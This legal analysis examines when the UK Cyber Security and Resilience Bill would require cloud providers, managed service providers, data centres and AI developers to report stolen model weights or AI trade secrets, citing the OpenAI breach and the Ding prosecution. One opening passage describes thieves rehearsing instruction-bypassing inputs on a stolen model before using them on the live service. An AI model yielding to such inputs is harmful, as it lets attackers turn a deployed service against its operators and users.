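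The factor on users' own systems somewhat strengthens the case for reporting. The group can test attacks on its copy of the model, such as inputs that make the model ignore its instructions, without the developer seeing. It can then use the successful ones against the live service, where the developer still runs the same model.

A cloud provider would probably have to report the theft of a leading model's weights from a British developer, because the loss of confidentiality is complete and permanent, and an economic effect and misuse are both plausible. It probably would not have to report the theft of an ordinary model's weights, because only one user is affected and service is not disrupted. The theft of an American developer's weights is harder to classify, even for a leading model, because most of the commercial loss would fall outside the UK.

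### The explanatory notes and the minister's account

Official accounts of clause 15 are broader than its text in places. According to the explanatory notes by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the new definition is meant to include incidents that have compromised a system's security but not yet caused significant disruption, and that could have significant impacts later. The notes give the examples of ransomware and "pre-positioning", in which attackers gain access to a network to exploit it in future.

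This helps the argument for reporting the example theft, since it shows that the government did not regard disruption as essential. But the notes use "could" here, while the reporting tests use "likely". The notes on regulation 12A also use "likely", so the broader wording explains only the definition of an incident. The notes also make a small mistake in describing the new definition as covering events capable of having an "actual" adverse effect, since the clause deletes that word.

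Narayan told the committee that one factor, "crucially", was whether the confidentiality, authenticity, integrity and availability of data had been compromised. Narayan left out the words "relating to users". The omission makes little difference for a cloud provider if customers' files count as relating to those customers, but it could matter a lot for an operator of essential services.

For the electricity network company whose demand-forecasting model the group copied, the loss of the weights' confidentiality would count under Narayan's summary. Under the text of regulation 11, it would count only if the weights were data relating to the company's users. A model trained on national demand figures and weather records contains no information about any customer, but one trained on individual households' meter readings might reveal some of those readings, which would give the company more reason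 to report. Otherwise, the best ground for reporting would be the intrusion into the control systems, if it made disruption of the electricity supply likely. The theft of the model would add almost nothing to the case for reporting, because the list for essential services does not include effects on the economy or society.

A court would start with the words of the Act. It could also read the explanatory notes to understand a provision's purpose and the problem it addresses, even if the provision was not ambiguous. In a 2022 case about fees for registering children as British citizens, the Supreme Court confirmed that such outside material has a secondary role and cannot override clear words. The notes could therefore help to defeat an argument that only disruption matters, but they could not justify reading "likely" as "could".

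Ministers' statements are harder to use. In *Pepper v Hart* (1993), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed judges to rely on them if the legislation is ambiguous or obscure, or if its literal meaning would be absurd. The statement must also be clear on the point in dispute. "Data relating to users" is arguably ambiguous when the data is a customer's stored files, but Narayan did not discuss that question, and a summary that omits the phrase is poor evidence of its meaning. For the electricity company's own model, the words are clear enough that a court would probably not consider the statement.

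### The theft through a managed service provider

An outside contractor may have the access needed to copy the weights without ever storing them. The Bill defines a managed service as the ongoing management of a customer's IT systems under a contract, for example through maintenance, monitoring or administration. The contractor must gain access, remotely or on the customer's premises, to systems that the customer relies on for its business. A medium-sized firm that looks after an AI developer's servers would normally qualify.

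The reporting test for managed service providers, in regulation 14E, has the same two conditions and seven factors as regulation 12A, but refers to the managed service instead of the digital service. The Bill excludes managed services from the definition of cloud computing, though a company that both rents out computers and manages them for a customer could fit either description. Which description applies has little effect on reporting, because the tests match and the Information Commission receives the reports in both cases.

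Suppose the group breaks into the software that the contractor uses to control its customers' servers remotely, and uses that software to copy the developer's weights. This affects the security of systems behind the managed service, so the condition on systems is met. The factor on users' data still applies even though the contractor never held the weights, because it does not depend on whose computers held the data. The factor on users' own systems is stronger than in the cloud case because the group entered the developer's systems through the contractor's access. The number of users affected may also be higher if the same software gave access to other customers.

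The contractor would probably have no duty to report if the group broke into the developer's network by another route, even if the contractor's staff were the first to notice the theft. The Bill refers separately to the systems that a customer relies on for its business and those that a contractor relies on to provide its service, which suggests that a break-in at the customer is not automatically an incident for the contractor. Against this, one could argue that the contractor also relies on the developer's systems, because it cannot manage them without connecting to them.

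More than one organisation may have to report the same theft. If the thieves used a contractor's access to enter a cloud provider's storage, the contractor and the cloud provider would each have to apply the reporting test to its own service. The cloud provider's full report would also have to include any details it knew of the separate incident at the contractor. Clause 15 has no such test for critical suppliers, so a supplier designated under the Bill would have to report under this clause only if it also belonged to another category the clause covers.

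Whether help desks have to report could also depend on the definition of a managed service. Attackers sometimes phone a help desk, pretend to be an employee and ask for a new password. Under the Bill as introduced, an outside firm whose help desk staff log in to the developer's systems to reset passwords could be a managed service provider. An amendment from Lord Clement-Jones in the August list would have excluded help desks that do not actively administer or manage the customer's systems. A firm that gave attackers an engineer's password might have had no duty to report the theft under that amendment, unless resetting a password counted as active administration.

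## Weights stolen from a data centre

Data centre operators often have no access to the computers in their buildings. Many rent out floor space, electricity, cooling and physical security to tenants, who install and run the machines. The Bill similarly defines a data centre service as providing a physical structure with supporting infrastructure and room for IT equipment. The infrastructure can be the electricity supply, environmental control such as air conditioning, or whatever keeps the building and equipment secure and resilient.

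The operator of a large enough data centre would become an operator of essential services. The Bill measures size by "rated IT load", the maximum electrical power available to the IT equipment, and sets two thresholds:

- **10 megawatts** for a data centre run "on an enterprise basis", which means that a business owns or manages it solely to provide IT services for itself
- **1 megawatt** for any other data centre

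A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt can run about 100 such servers and 10 megawatts about 1,000. Developers train leading models on many thousands of chips, so a training site would pass either threshold. But the weights in the example theft take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one storage drive, so a developer could keep a copy in a data centre far below both thresholds. The lower threshold is about 1/2,000 of the UK's total data centre capacity, which *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) puts at approximately 2 gigawatts.

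The minister, Narayan, defended the thresholds on 5 February 2026 by describing capacity as a proxy for how essential a data centre is (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Narayan added that the rules on critical suppliers would partly cover smaller sites that essential services depend on. Those rules would not help with reporting, because Clause 15 contains no reporting test for critical suppliers. Ofcom could use its existing power in regulation 8 to designate a smaller data centre as an operator of essential services, but that power depends on how much disruption an incident would cause. A broader proposal from Baroness Kidron, in the August list of amendments published by UK Parliament, would cover a data centre of any size if Ofcom considered that an incident there would probably do significant harm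 to the economy or to everyday life.

The Bill as introduced made Ofcom and the Secretary of State joint regulators of data centres, but government amendments debated on 5 February proposed making Ofcom the sole regulator. Natalie Black of Ofcom told MPs that data centres would bring "quite a substantial increase in responsibilities", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses*. The regime would also apply to the government's own data centres, except those of the intelligence agencies and commercial services that handle secret or top secret material for the government. If the group copied weights from an exempt data centre, regulation 11A would not apply.

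### Regulation 11A and near misses

Under new regulation 11A, an operator must report an incident that "could have had, has had, is having or is likely to have" any one of these effects:

1. a significant impact on the operation or security of the systems that it relies on to provide its data centre service in the UK
2. a significant impact on the continuity of that service
3. any other significant impact in the UK

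Regulation 11A does not list factors to consider, unlike the tests for cloud providers and most other regulated persons. Ofcom could therefore directly consider a foreign state's gain from stolen weights as a matter of national security.

An operator also need not ask whether weights are "data relating to users", the phrase that causes difficulty for other services. That difficulty may shrink, because Baroness Lloyd of Effra tabled government amendments in August to delete the words "users of" from the other tests, so that any data relating to the service would count.

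The words "could have had" extend the duty to near misses. Suppose an intruder gains control of a data centre's cooling system, but staff shut them out before anything overheats. The incident has had no significant effect on the service and is no longer likely to have one. The operator must still report it, because the intruder could have forced thousands of servers to shut down.

Narayan justified this wider duty, which applies to "that sector alone", by citing the economy's "systemic dependence" on data centres. One building may house computers for hospitals, banks and the cloud companies that serve them, so a single failure can affect many organisations at once. Clark and colleagues note that the government has treated data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024. But Narayan's reasoning applies better to power and cooling failures than to the example theft, because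 copying one tenant's files does not affect the other tenants.

The near-miss rule also weakens Narayan's assurance that unsuccessful phishing emails would not be reportable. For a data centre, the test includes whether an incident could have had a significant impact, and an email that nearly tricked an engineer into giving away the password to the cooling controls arguably could have. In the debate reproduced by TheyWorkForYou, Spencer quoted Sanjana Mehta of ISC2, an association of cyber security professionals, warning that organisations may report too much without clear thresholds. Narayan promised thresholds for each sector, but described them as showing when an incident has had, or is likely to have, a significant impact, so they may not clarify how remote a possibility "could have had" covers.

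### A break-in through the operator's network

Suppose the AI developer rents space in a data centre above the threshold, and the group breaks into the operator's own network. Operators use such networks to control power, cooling, door locks and cameras. Some also offer to restart or repair tenants' machines remotely. The group takes over that remote access and uses it to copy the weights from the developer's servers.

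The operator would almost certainly have to report this, because the group took control of systems that the operator relies on to provide its service. That is a significant impact on the systems' security, and the group might also have been able to use them to cut the power. The duty would be the same if the group had copied nothing. Baroness Neville-Jones's proposal to delete "could have had" would probably make no difference, because the operator had already lost control of its systems.

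A smaller break-in might not be reportable. If the group got no further than a marketing employee's mailbox, the operator could argue that the systems behind its service were never at risk. That argument might depend on whether the mailbox contained a password that worked elsewhere.

### A break-in through the tenant's software

In another version, the group exploits a flaw in the developer's own software and never accesses the operator's systems. The stolen data leaves over an internet connection that the developer bought from a telecoms company. The operator keeps supplying space, power and cooling as the contract requires.

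The theft has no impact on the operator's systems or the continuity of its service. Ofcom could ask whether the group might have caused such an impact, since anyone who controls thousands of AI chips can start and stop them together, and large swings in power demand can strain a building's electrical equipment. But the group would need to control much of the site to do this. Otherwise, the operator must report the theft only if it counts as "any other impact".

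The literal reading supports a duty to report. The definition of an incident covers harm to network and information systems in general, so an attack on a tenant's servers qualifies. For other services the Bill requires an effect on the systems behind the regulated service, but the drafters left that condition out of regulation 11A. They also tied the first two kinds of impact to the operator's service but wrote "any other impact, in the United Kingdom or any part of it" without mentioning the service. If a foreign state could use the stolen model to attack British hospitals, the theft could have a significant impact in the UK.

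Taken literally, however, the definition requires no connection with a data centre. An operator that read in a newspaper about hackers shutting down an airline's booking system would be aware of an incident with a significant impact in the UK, and would have 24 hours to notify Ofcom. Parliament cannot have intended that, so a court would have to infer some connection, either that the incident happened inside the data centre or that it involved the service the operator provides.

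Several parts of regulation 11A suggest that it concerns incidents relating to the operator's own service. It applies to an operator only "so far as it provides" a data centre service, and each notification must name the service "to which the incident relates". A flaw in a tenant's software relates to the tenant's business and has little to do with the supply of space and electricity. If a separate incident at another regulated person caused the operator's incident, the full report must give details of both, which suggests that the drafters did not automatically treat a tenant's incident as the operator's.

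Regulation 11B, which covers what happens after a report, has a similar emphasis. It allows the NCSC to warn foreign authorities about an incident that has affected, or is likely to affect, the systems or continuity of data centre services in their countries. It does not mention other kinds of impact, so even if the operator reported the theft, the NCSC could not use this power to warn another country merely because the stolen model might be dangerous there.

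The purpose of the regime also supports the narrower reading. The law firm Gowling WLG says the operator's security duty covers the networks and information systems that support its data centre services. An operator has no duty to secure its tenants' software, so it would be strange to make it report every serious breach of that software. In the Lords debate recorded by Westminster Brief, the government's speaker said the Bill would ensure that data centres "take steps to secure their networks". The Bill also provides that running a data centre does not by itself make a company a managed service provider, which keeps housing computers separate from managing them.

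The phrase "any other impact" would add something even on the narrower reading, which answers the argument that it must be read literally to have any effect. For example, an electrical fault might destroy one tenant's equipment while barely affecting the operator's systems or its service to anyone else. If that equipment held a hospital's only copy of its patient records, the fault would have a significant impact outside the building and would plainly relate to the operator's service.

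Another argument against the narrower reading is that it may leave nobody with a duty to report the theft. A tenant that is a cloud provider has its own reporting duty, but the Bill does not regulate AI developers as such. Although this gap is real, regulation 11A would be a roundabout way to fill it, because it would put the duty on the company that knows least about the stolen model. In ordinary speech, "data centre incident" could mean either an incident in a data centre or an incident affecting one, so the name does not settle the question.

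The narrower reading is better overall, and under it the operator would probably have no duty to report. Ofcom could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance.

### What the operator could know

The duty begins only when the operator "is aware" of a data centre incident, and in this scenario the operator may never find out. It can see how much electricity the developer's machines use, how warm they are and who has opened the doors, but copying files at 9 megabits a second would hardly change any of these. If the operator also sold the developer its internet connection, it could measure the traffic. However, the thieves would normally encrypt what they sent, and a slow flow of encrypted data looks like ordinary business traffic.

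Regulation 11A does not require an operator to examine tenants' files. Most tenants would refuse, and many encrypt their storage, which the operator could not read. The operator would therefore usually learn of the theft from the developer, the police or the press.

On the literal reading, a phone call from the developer could start the operator's 24-hour deadline. The operator would then have to rely solely on the developer's account to judge the significance of a model it had never seen. The full report only has to contain what the operator knows, so Ofcom might receive little more than the developer's name and the date of the call. A developer that wanted to keep the theft secret would also have a reason not to tell the operator.

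### A stolen storage device

Someone could also walk out of the building with a drive that holds the weights. Unlike in the example theft, the original device is gone, but the service can keep running if the developer has other copies. The developer is also likely to notice sooner, since a storage system normally raises an alarm when a drive disappears.

Theft from a data centre involves the operator's own service even on the narrower reading. The Bill's definition of supporting infrastructure includes infrastructure that keeps tenants' IT equipment secure, and physical causes count as much as hacking. If the thief disabled an electronic lock or used a forged pass, the theft affected the security of systems the operator relies on. If the thief followed an employee through an open door, those systems may have worked as designed, but the loss still relates to the operator's service and could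 count as "any other impact". An operator should report the theft of a leading model's weights in either case.

Encryption makes the theft less serious but does not clearly remove the duty to report. A thief who cannot decrypt a stolen drive has not obtained the weights. Even a readable drive may hold only fragments of them, because large storage systems often spread each file over many drives. Ofcom could still treat the theft as a near miss, because a thief who reached the drives could have taken others or disconnected the power. The case for reporting is much weaker if the thief was one of the developer's own engineers, whom the operator had correctly let in.

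### Developers with their own data centres

An AI developer that runs its own large data centre in the UK would have duties under regulation 11A as the operator. The Bill applies whether or not the company is established in the UK, so it would cover an American developer with such a data centre.

The 10-megawatt threshold would apply if the site's sole purpose was to provide IT services for the developer's business. Training models plainly fits this purpose. Answering customers' questions probably does too, because the customers buy the developer's product and do not rent its computers. If the developer also rented spare servers to other companies, the site would no longer have a sole purpose and the 1-megawatt threshold would apply. The choice of threshold matters only for sites between 1 and 10 megawatts, and most sites used to train leading models are larger.

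A regulated developer may still not have to report the example theft. The data centre service is still the building, with its power, cooling and security, and the servers that hold the weights are not obviously systems "relied on to provide" it. The developer could argue that the theft affected only its AI business, not its data centre business.

That argument is less convincing when the developer runs its own data centre. An enterprise data centre has no outside tenants, so the main reason to regulate it is the importance of its owner's computing. The developer also knows what the files were and what the model can do, so the practical objection to making an operator report on a tenant's data does not apply. If the group came in through a network that also controls the building's power or cooling, the developer would have to report the break-in for that reason alone. If the group reached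 only the model servers, it is arguable whether the developer must report, but the case for a duty is stronger than it is for an operator that only houses the servers.

Regulation 11A covers only data centre services provided in the UK. A British developer that keeps its weights entirely in data centres abroad would have no duty under it.

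## Weights stolen from the AI developer itself

If someone steals a model's weights from the developer's own servers, the developer may have no duty to report the theft to any regulator, however dangerous the model is. AI development is not an essential service or a digital service under the 2018 Regulations, and the Bill as introduced did not make it one.

In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, a minister explains that the scope is narrow because the government focused on essential services whose failure "poses imminent threat to life". An AI developer's failure might only inconvenience its customers, even if its servers hold model weights that a foreign state badly wants.

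Members of the House of Lords objected to the omission, complaining in the debate of 14 July that the Bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). In August, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of relevant digital services, according to the amendments published by UK Parliament. That would have brought many developers into the regime at once.

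The proposal probably did not become part of the Bill. Its stated purpose was to probe whether the existing definition already covered generative AI models, and peers usually withdraw probing amendments once a minister has answered. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article published by the news site UnHerd on 24 October, Smith (2026) argued that the Bill could apply to developers as critical suppliers. Smith would have had little need for that argument if AI services were already on the list.

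### How a developer could become a regulated person

A developer may have duties because of its other activities. If it runs a large enough data centre in the UK, it would be an operator of essential services for that site. If it manages customers' IT systems under contract, it could be a managed service provider. Its online service might also count as cloud computing, because customers use the model remotely and on demand, on shared computers whose number can grow or shrink automatically. The developer could argue that customers are buying a model's output, not computing resources. Kidron's amendment suggests that peers were also unsure about this.

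The exemption for small providers of digital and managed services uses a European definition of a small enterprise, which requires fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A developer with 40 staff and few sales could therefore be exempt even if it had built a very capable model with investors' money. Kidron proposed an exception for small digital service providers whose services posed a disproportionate risk to public safety or national security, as judged by the Information Commission or the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

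Otherwise, the regime would cover the developer only if a regulator designated it as a critical supplier or ministers extended the regime to AI development.

### The conditions for designating a critical supplier

New regulation 14H lets a regulator designate a supplier that meets four conditions:

1. **Direct supply.** The company supplies goods or services directly to an operator of essential services, a relevant digital service provider or a managed service provider.
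2. **Reliance on systems.** It relies on network and information systems to make that supply.
3. **Disruption.** The regulator considers that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt its regulated customers' services, and that this would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on everyday life, at least in part of the UK.
4. **No duplication.** The company is not already a regulated person for the same service.

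Suppose a developer contracts directly with thirty hospital trusts to supply a model that sorts scans by urgency, and runs the model on its own servers. If those servers failed, urgent cases might wait in the same queue as routine ones. The health regulator could reasonably find that the developer met all four conditions.

The first condition would exclude the developer if the hospitals bought their scanning software from another company that paid the developer for access to the model. The developer would then supply the software company, not the hospitals. In UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed closing this gap by including supply "through one or more intermediaries". But a developer that sells its model through a large cloud company already supplies a regulated person directly. The Information Commission could therefore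 designate the developer if an incident could disrupt the cloud service or other regulated services that the developer supplies.

The fourth condition prevents a developer from having two sets of duties for the same service. If a developer's online service already counts as cloud computing, no regulator can designate the developer for that service. A regulator could still designate the developer for a separate business, such as licensing models for power companies to run.

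Regulators must also consider whether customers could get the same thing elsewhere after an incident. This would often count against designating the developer of a general-purpose model, because several companies sell comparable models and some software can switch between them in minutes. A hospital that has spent months checking one model's accuracy on its own scans cannot switch so easily. Spencer, the shadow minister, doubted that regulators could make such judgements. In the debate reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* (2026), he asked whether a regulator would have to find out which taxi firms near a hospital were available in practice.

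Before it designates a company, a regulator must also consider whether the customers' own security duties could control the risk and whether another regulator already oversees the company adequately. The regulator must also consult other interested regulators, give the company written reasons and allow it a reasonable time to respond.

Regulation 14H applies to a supplier whether or not it is established in the UK, and even if it delivers its goods or services abroad. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister, Narayan, presented this reach as a strength of the Bill when MPs discussed Britain's resilience and its own technological capability.

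Narayan called the test for designation "a very high bar indeed". Spencer thought it excluded almost nobody, since nearly every supplier uses a computer system and a hospital would soon stop working without its cleaners or porters. The wording partly supports Spencer's criticism, because an incident needs only the "potential" to disrupt a service. But the second half of the disruption condition is stricter, and regulators can choose whether to designate a supplier. The test's strictness in practice will therefore depend largely on the regulators' restraint.

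### Why a dangerous model is not enough

Regulation 14H is about how much other organisations depend on a supplier. Suppose a developer builds a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and sells it only to twenty unregulated software companies. A foreign state could do great damage with a copy, but no regulator could designate the developer, because it supplies no regulated person. The developer of the scan-sorting model, however, could be designated even if its weights would be useless to an attacker.

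Read literally, the disruption condition could cover theft, but the duty to consider alternative sources shows that the drafters had an interrupted supply in mind. A state that stole a model might use it to attack the hospitals that the developer supplies, which would make the theft an incident with the potential to disrupt their services. However, buying a model from another supplier would not help a hospital under such an attack.

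The link is closer if the thief studies the copy to find inputs that make the live model fail. The attack would then disrupt the hospitals through the product they bought, and a regulator could properly take that into account. The regulator would still need to find that the failure was likely to have a significant impact, which depends on what the hospitals use the model for.

Designation alone would also not create a reporting duty. Narayan told MPs that secondary legislation would set critical suppliers' security duties after a consultation. The government has given early notification of serious incidents as an example of what those duties might include, but has not said whether an incident without disruption could be serious. According to TheyWorkForYou, Conservative MP Lincoln Jopp complained that the official impact assessment could not estimate how many small and medium-sized firms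 regulators would designate or what the duties would cost.

A regulator that read about the example theft in a newspaper could not quickly designate the developer to force a report. It would first have to consult and hear the developer's objections, and the designation would take effect on a date set in the final notice. The secondary legislation would determine whether a supplier had to report a theft that happened before that date but was discovered afterwards.

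An AI developer that runs a model for an energy company could qualify as a critical supplier under the Bill, wherever the developer is based. Smith goes further, arguing that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), both the model and its developer could qualify. But a regulator can designate only a "person", such as a company, not a model, and using a model does not by itself satisfy the disruption condition.

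The argument is weakest for open-weight models. An energy company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines does not depend on the developer's servers, so an incident at the developer would rarely interrupt the company's work. Nobody needs to steal these weights either, because they are already public. The government does not appear to have replied to Smith. The closest thing to an answer is Narayan's remark about a high bar eight months earlier, but Narayan did not mention AI developers.

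### The power to add AI development

Ministers could avoid these difficulties by using their power under Part 3 of the Bill to add new activities to the regime. They would specify the activity in secondary legislation, choose a regulator for it and impose requirements on the organisations that carry it out. The requirements could include a duty to report the theft of weights, whether or not a service had stopped.

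The power is limited, however, to activities that are essential to the economy or society. Smith describes Britain as dependent on access to American and Chinese models, which supports treating the supply of AI models as essential. The argument is weaker for companies that train models but have not released them, because nobody yet depends on those models. Lord Birt and others proposed extending the power to activities with "an impact on national security or defence". That would have let ministers regulate AI development because of what a thief might do with a model.

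Some of the amendments that UK Parliament published in August would also have made ministers extend the law to food retail, vehicle manufacturing, the space sector and services for political parties. None of the amendments would have required them to add AI development.

### A developer regulated as a digital service provider

If the developer's online service does count as cloud computing and the company is too large for the exemption, the company would have to apply the same two conditions in new regulation 12A that a cloud provider applies.

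The condition on systems is easy to meet if the group copied the weights from the servers that answer users' questions. It is probably also met if the group copied them from a separate storage system that those servers load the weights from whenever they restart.

The result may differ for an unreleased model. If its weights sit on a research network that the live service does not use, the theft has not affected the systems behind that service, and the developer need not consider the impact. This is a serious gap, because thieves may want an unreleased model more than one already on sale. The developer would lose this argument if the thieves had broken into a login system that protected both networks.

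For a released model, most of the seven factors in regulation 12A give little reason to report the theft. The group disrupted no service and affected no users directly. Under the Bill as introduced, the factor on compromised data covered only data relating to users, and the weights contain no such data unless the model can reproduce users' conversations. The case for reporting would rest mainly on the factor that covers the economy and the day-to-day functioning of society.

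The Bill as introduced gave a cloud provider storing the weights a stronger reason to report their theft than it gave the developer, because the developer is the provider's customer and the stolen file is that customer's data.

The government's August amendments largely remove this anomaly by extending the factor to any data relating to the service. Model weights plainly qualify, since the service cannot run without them. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) described the broader wording as a proposal on 25 August. By 4 September, Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) was reporting that the government had widened the data providers must consider. The final Act will very probably contain this change, because the Commons rejected only one Lords amendment in November and the government had little reason to oppose its own amendment.

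Even with the new wording, lost confidentiality is only one factor, and the developer must still judge whether the impact in the UK is significant. The most important evidence will usually be what the model can do. A cloud provider may not know this, but a developer normally tests its models before release. If those tests showed that the model could break into well-defended company networks, the developer would find it hard to argue that a hostile state's theft of the model was unlikely to have a significant impact. The developer would probably have to report that theft, but probably not the theft of a model that only wrote advertising copy.

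A developer that reported the theft might also have to warn customers whom the incident had probably harmed and, as Business Quarter explains, update them as it developed. In the example theft, these might be businesses that let the model operate their systems, because the thief could use the stolen copy to practise attacks on them. Someone who only asks the model for recipes would hardly need a warning.

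In August, Baroness Harding proposed a much simpler rule that would have required regulated persons to report every incident affecting their systems within 72 hours, including those below the normal threshold. Her clause would also have let unregulated organisations report significant incidents voluntarily without taking on new liabilities. An unregulated AI developer could have used that protection, although the clause did not specify which regulator to approach. The Lords seem not to have adopted the proposal, since in late November Business Quarter was still describing a duty to report significant incidents.

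### Weights kept in the United States

Now suppose that the developer is American, keeps every copy of the weights in the United States and sells its online service in Britain, and that the group works for a third country. If the service counts as cloud computing, the location of the developer's offices or servers does not exempt it from the duty. If its principal office is abroad, it must also nominate a representative whom the Information Commission or GCHQ can contact.

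Where the harm occurs affects whether the theft must be reported. BCLP's *Meeting the cyber security challenge*, a law firm's guide, quotes the requirement for essential services that the impact be "in the United Kingdom or any part of it", and the test for digital services has the same limit. The American company and its investors would bear most of the loss from missed sales, while its British customers would notice no change. The duty to report would therefore depend on what the thief was likely to do in Britain.

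If the third country regularly attacked British networks and the model was good at hacking, a significant impact in the UK might well be likely. If the country wanted the model only to help its engineers design aircraft, the developer would probably have no duty to report, even if the American government considered the theft a grave loss. The developer often could not tell which case it faced, because it can take months to work out who carried out an attack. Without evidence about the thief, it could plausibly say it was not aware of a notifiable incident.

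SCL's *UK Cybersecurity Reform* argues that limiting reports to incidents that affect users within a country prevents overreach and spares regulators irrelevant information. It notes that European Union rules could require a company to report an incident that happened outside the EU and had no effect on services inside it. It also calls for the Bill to be clearer about the territorial limit.

That reasoning works well for an outage, which affects the places where people lose the service, but less well for stolen weights, because a thief can use a copy against any country. The NCSC would want to know that a hostile state had obtained a powerful hacking tool, wherever it came from. A limit based on effects on British users would also be narrower than the Bill's wording, which covers any significant impact in the UK, and would probably exclude the example theft.

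Most victims are likely to be foreign developers. Smith writes that the UK has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, although Google DeepMind, which the American company Alphabet owns, has its headquarters in London. A theft from Google DeepMind would come closer to requiring a report than one from a wholly American developer, because some of the lost investment and jobs could be in Britain.

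## Algorithmic secrets stolen from office systems

Two of the best-documented thefts from leading AI companies involved no model weights. An outsider took design details from OpenAI employees' messages, and a Google engineer copied internal documents about supercomputers. Neither theft is known to have interrupted a service. A British company that suffered the same losses would probably not have to report them under the Bill, even if it were a regulated person, because its customers would not depend on the systems that held the stolen material.

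### The intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report based on accounts from two people who knew of the incident.

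Executives told employees about the theft at a company meeting in April 2023, so OpenAI noticed it within a few months at most. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement body. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought the theft did not endanger national security, since they took the hacker for a private individual and knew of no links to another state. The public learned of the theft from the press in July 2024, about 15 months after employees did.

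Neither reason concerns the value of what the hacker took. The second also relied on the company's judgement of who was responsible, and even a private individual can sell secrets to a government. The Star mentions no arrest. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company had accused him of leaking other information and that its motive was political. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

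### Linwei Ding and Google

Courthouse News reported that Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer to help develop its supercomputing data centres. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* puts the main copying between May 2022 and April 2023, when Ding moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, shortly before resigning, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

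A Google security manager told the jury that Ding had evaded the company's internal security systems. He did so by cutting and pasting the data in a way that removed identifying information, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still worked at Google 19 months after the copying began, which suggests the company had not noticed it. In 2023 he also founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

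The public learned of the theft when a grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven categories of secrets, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each (US Department of Justice, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*). A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts on which he had been convicted, finding too little evidence that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

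The seven convictions for theft remained. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, reported as either $2,500 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*) or $25,000 (Business Today, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction.

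In a later insider case, the AI company xAI alleged in a lawsuit filed in California in August 2025 that a former engineer had copied confidential files about its Grok model before leaving to join OpenAI.

### Systems "relied on to provide" the service

Suppose a British AI developer counts as a digital service provider because its online service is a form of cloud computing. The first of the Bill's two conditions for reporting is that the incident has affected the operation or security of systems "relied on to provide" that service. This depends on which system the thief reached, not on the value of the files. Stealing the company's most valuable research from an office network might therefore not meet the condition, even though stealing a trivial file from the servers that answer users' questions could.

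The table applies this condition to four things the group might copy from the developer.

| What the group copies | Where the developer usually keeps it | Does the theft affect systems the service relies on? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in live use | The servers that run the model, or the storage they load it from | Yes |
| An unreleased model's weights | A research network | Usually not, unless that network shares storage or a login system with the live service |
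| Training code | A code repository | Usually not, unless the same repository supplies the live service's software |
| Staff messages | Email and messaging systems | Usually not, unless the messages reveal a way into the live service |

The theft of an unreleased model's weights from a separate research network normally falls outside the condition, but the developer may not discover it until after the model's release. If the group copies the weights in March, and the developer releases the model in June and discovers the theft in July, the service may by then rely on the storage system that the group broke into.

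The Bill does not specify whether the service must rely on the system at the time of the theft. The developer could argue that the theft ended before any customer relied on the model. A regulator could answer that the incident "has affected" a system the service now relies on, and that the thief can use the copy to practise attacks on the live model. The regulator's argument is stronger if the group still had access in June, because the incident would then have continued after the release.

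Developers often keep the code that trains a model apart from the code that runs it. Losing the training code would then delay the next model, but the existing one would go on answering questions. If one repository holds both and automatically sends new versions of the software to the live servers, however, the service relies on that repository, and an intruder who can read the training code may also be able to alter what customers receive. A developer that keeps all its code in one place may therefore have to report a theft that a developer with separate repositories would not.

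The developer could also lose its training methods through messages in which engineers discuss them, as OpenAI did. A regulator might argue that the service relies on the messaging system because engineers use it to coordinate repairs. But by that reasoning the service would also rely on the telephones and the office calendar, and the condition would exclude very little.

The Bill's wording elsewhere supports the narrower reading. Its definition of a managed service refers to systems a customer relies on "in connection with a business or other activity", a phrase that would easily cover office messaging. The drafters did not use it in the reporting tests.

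If the stolen messages included a password for the live servers, the theft would still have affected the live system's security, even if the thief never used the password. The servers would be less able to resist attack until somebody changed the password. The same applies to messages about a flaw that the developer has not yet repaired.

These three kinds of theft may also fail the second condition, which is a significant impact in the UK. The government's August amendment on data relating to the service strengthens the case for reporting theft of the current model's training code, but hardly strengthens it when the model is not yet part of any service.

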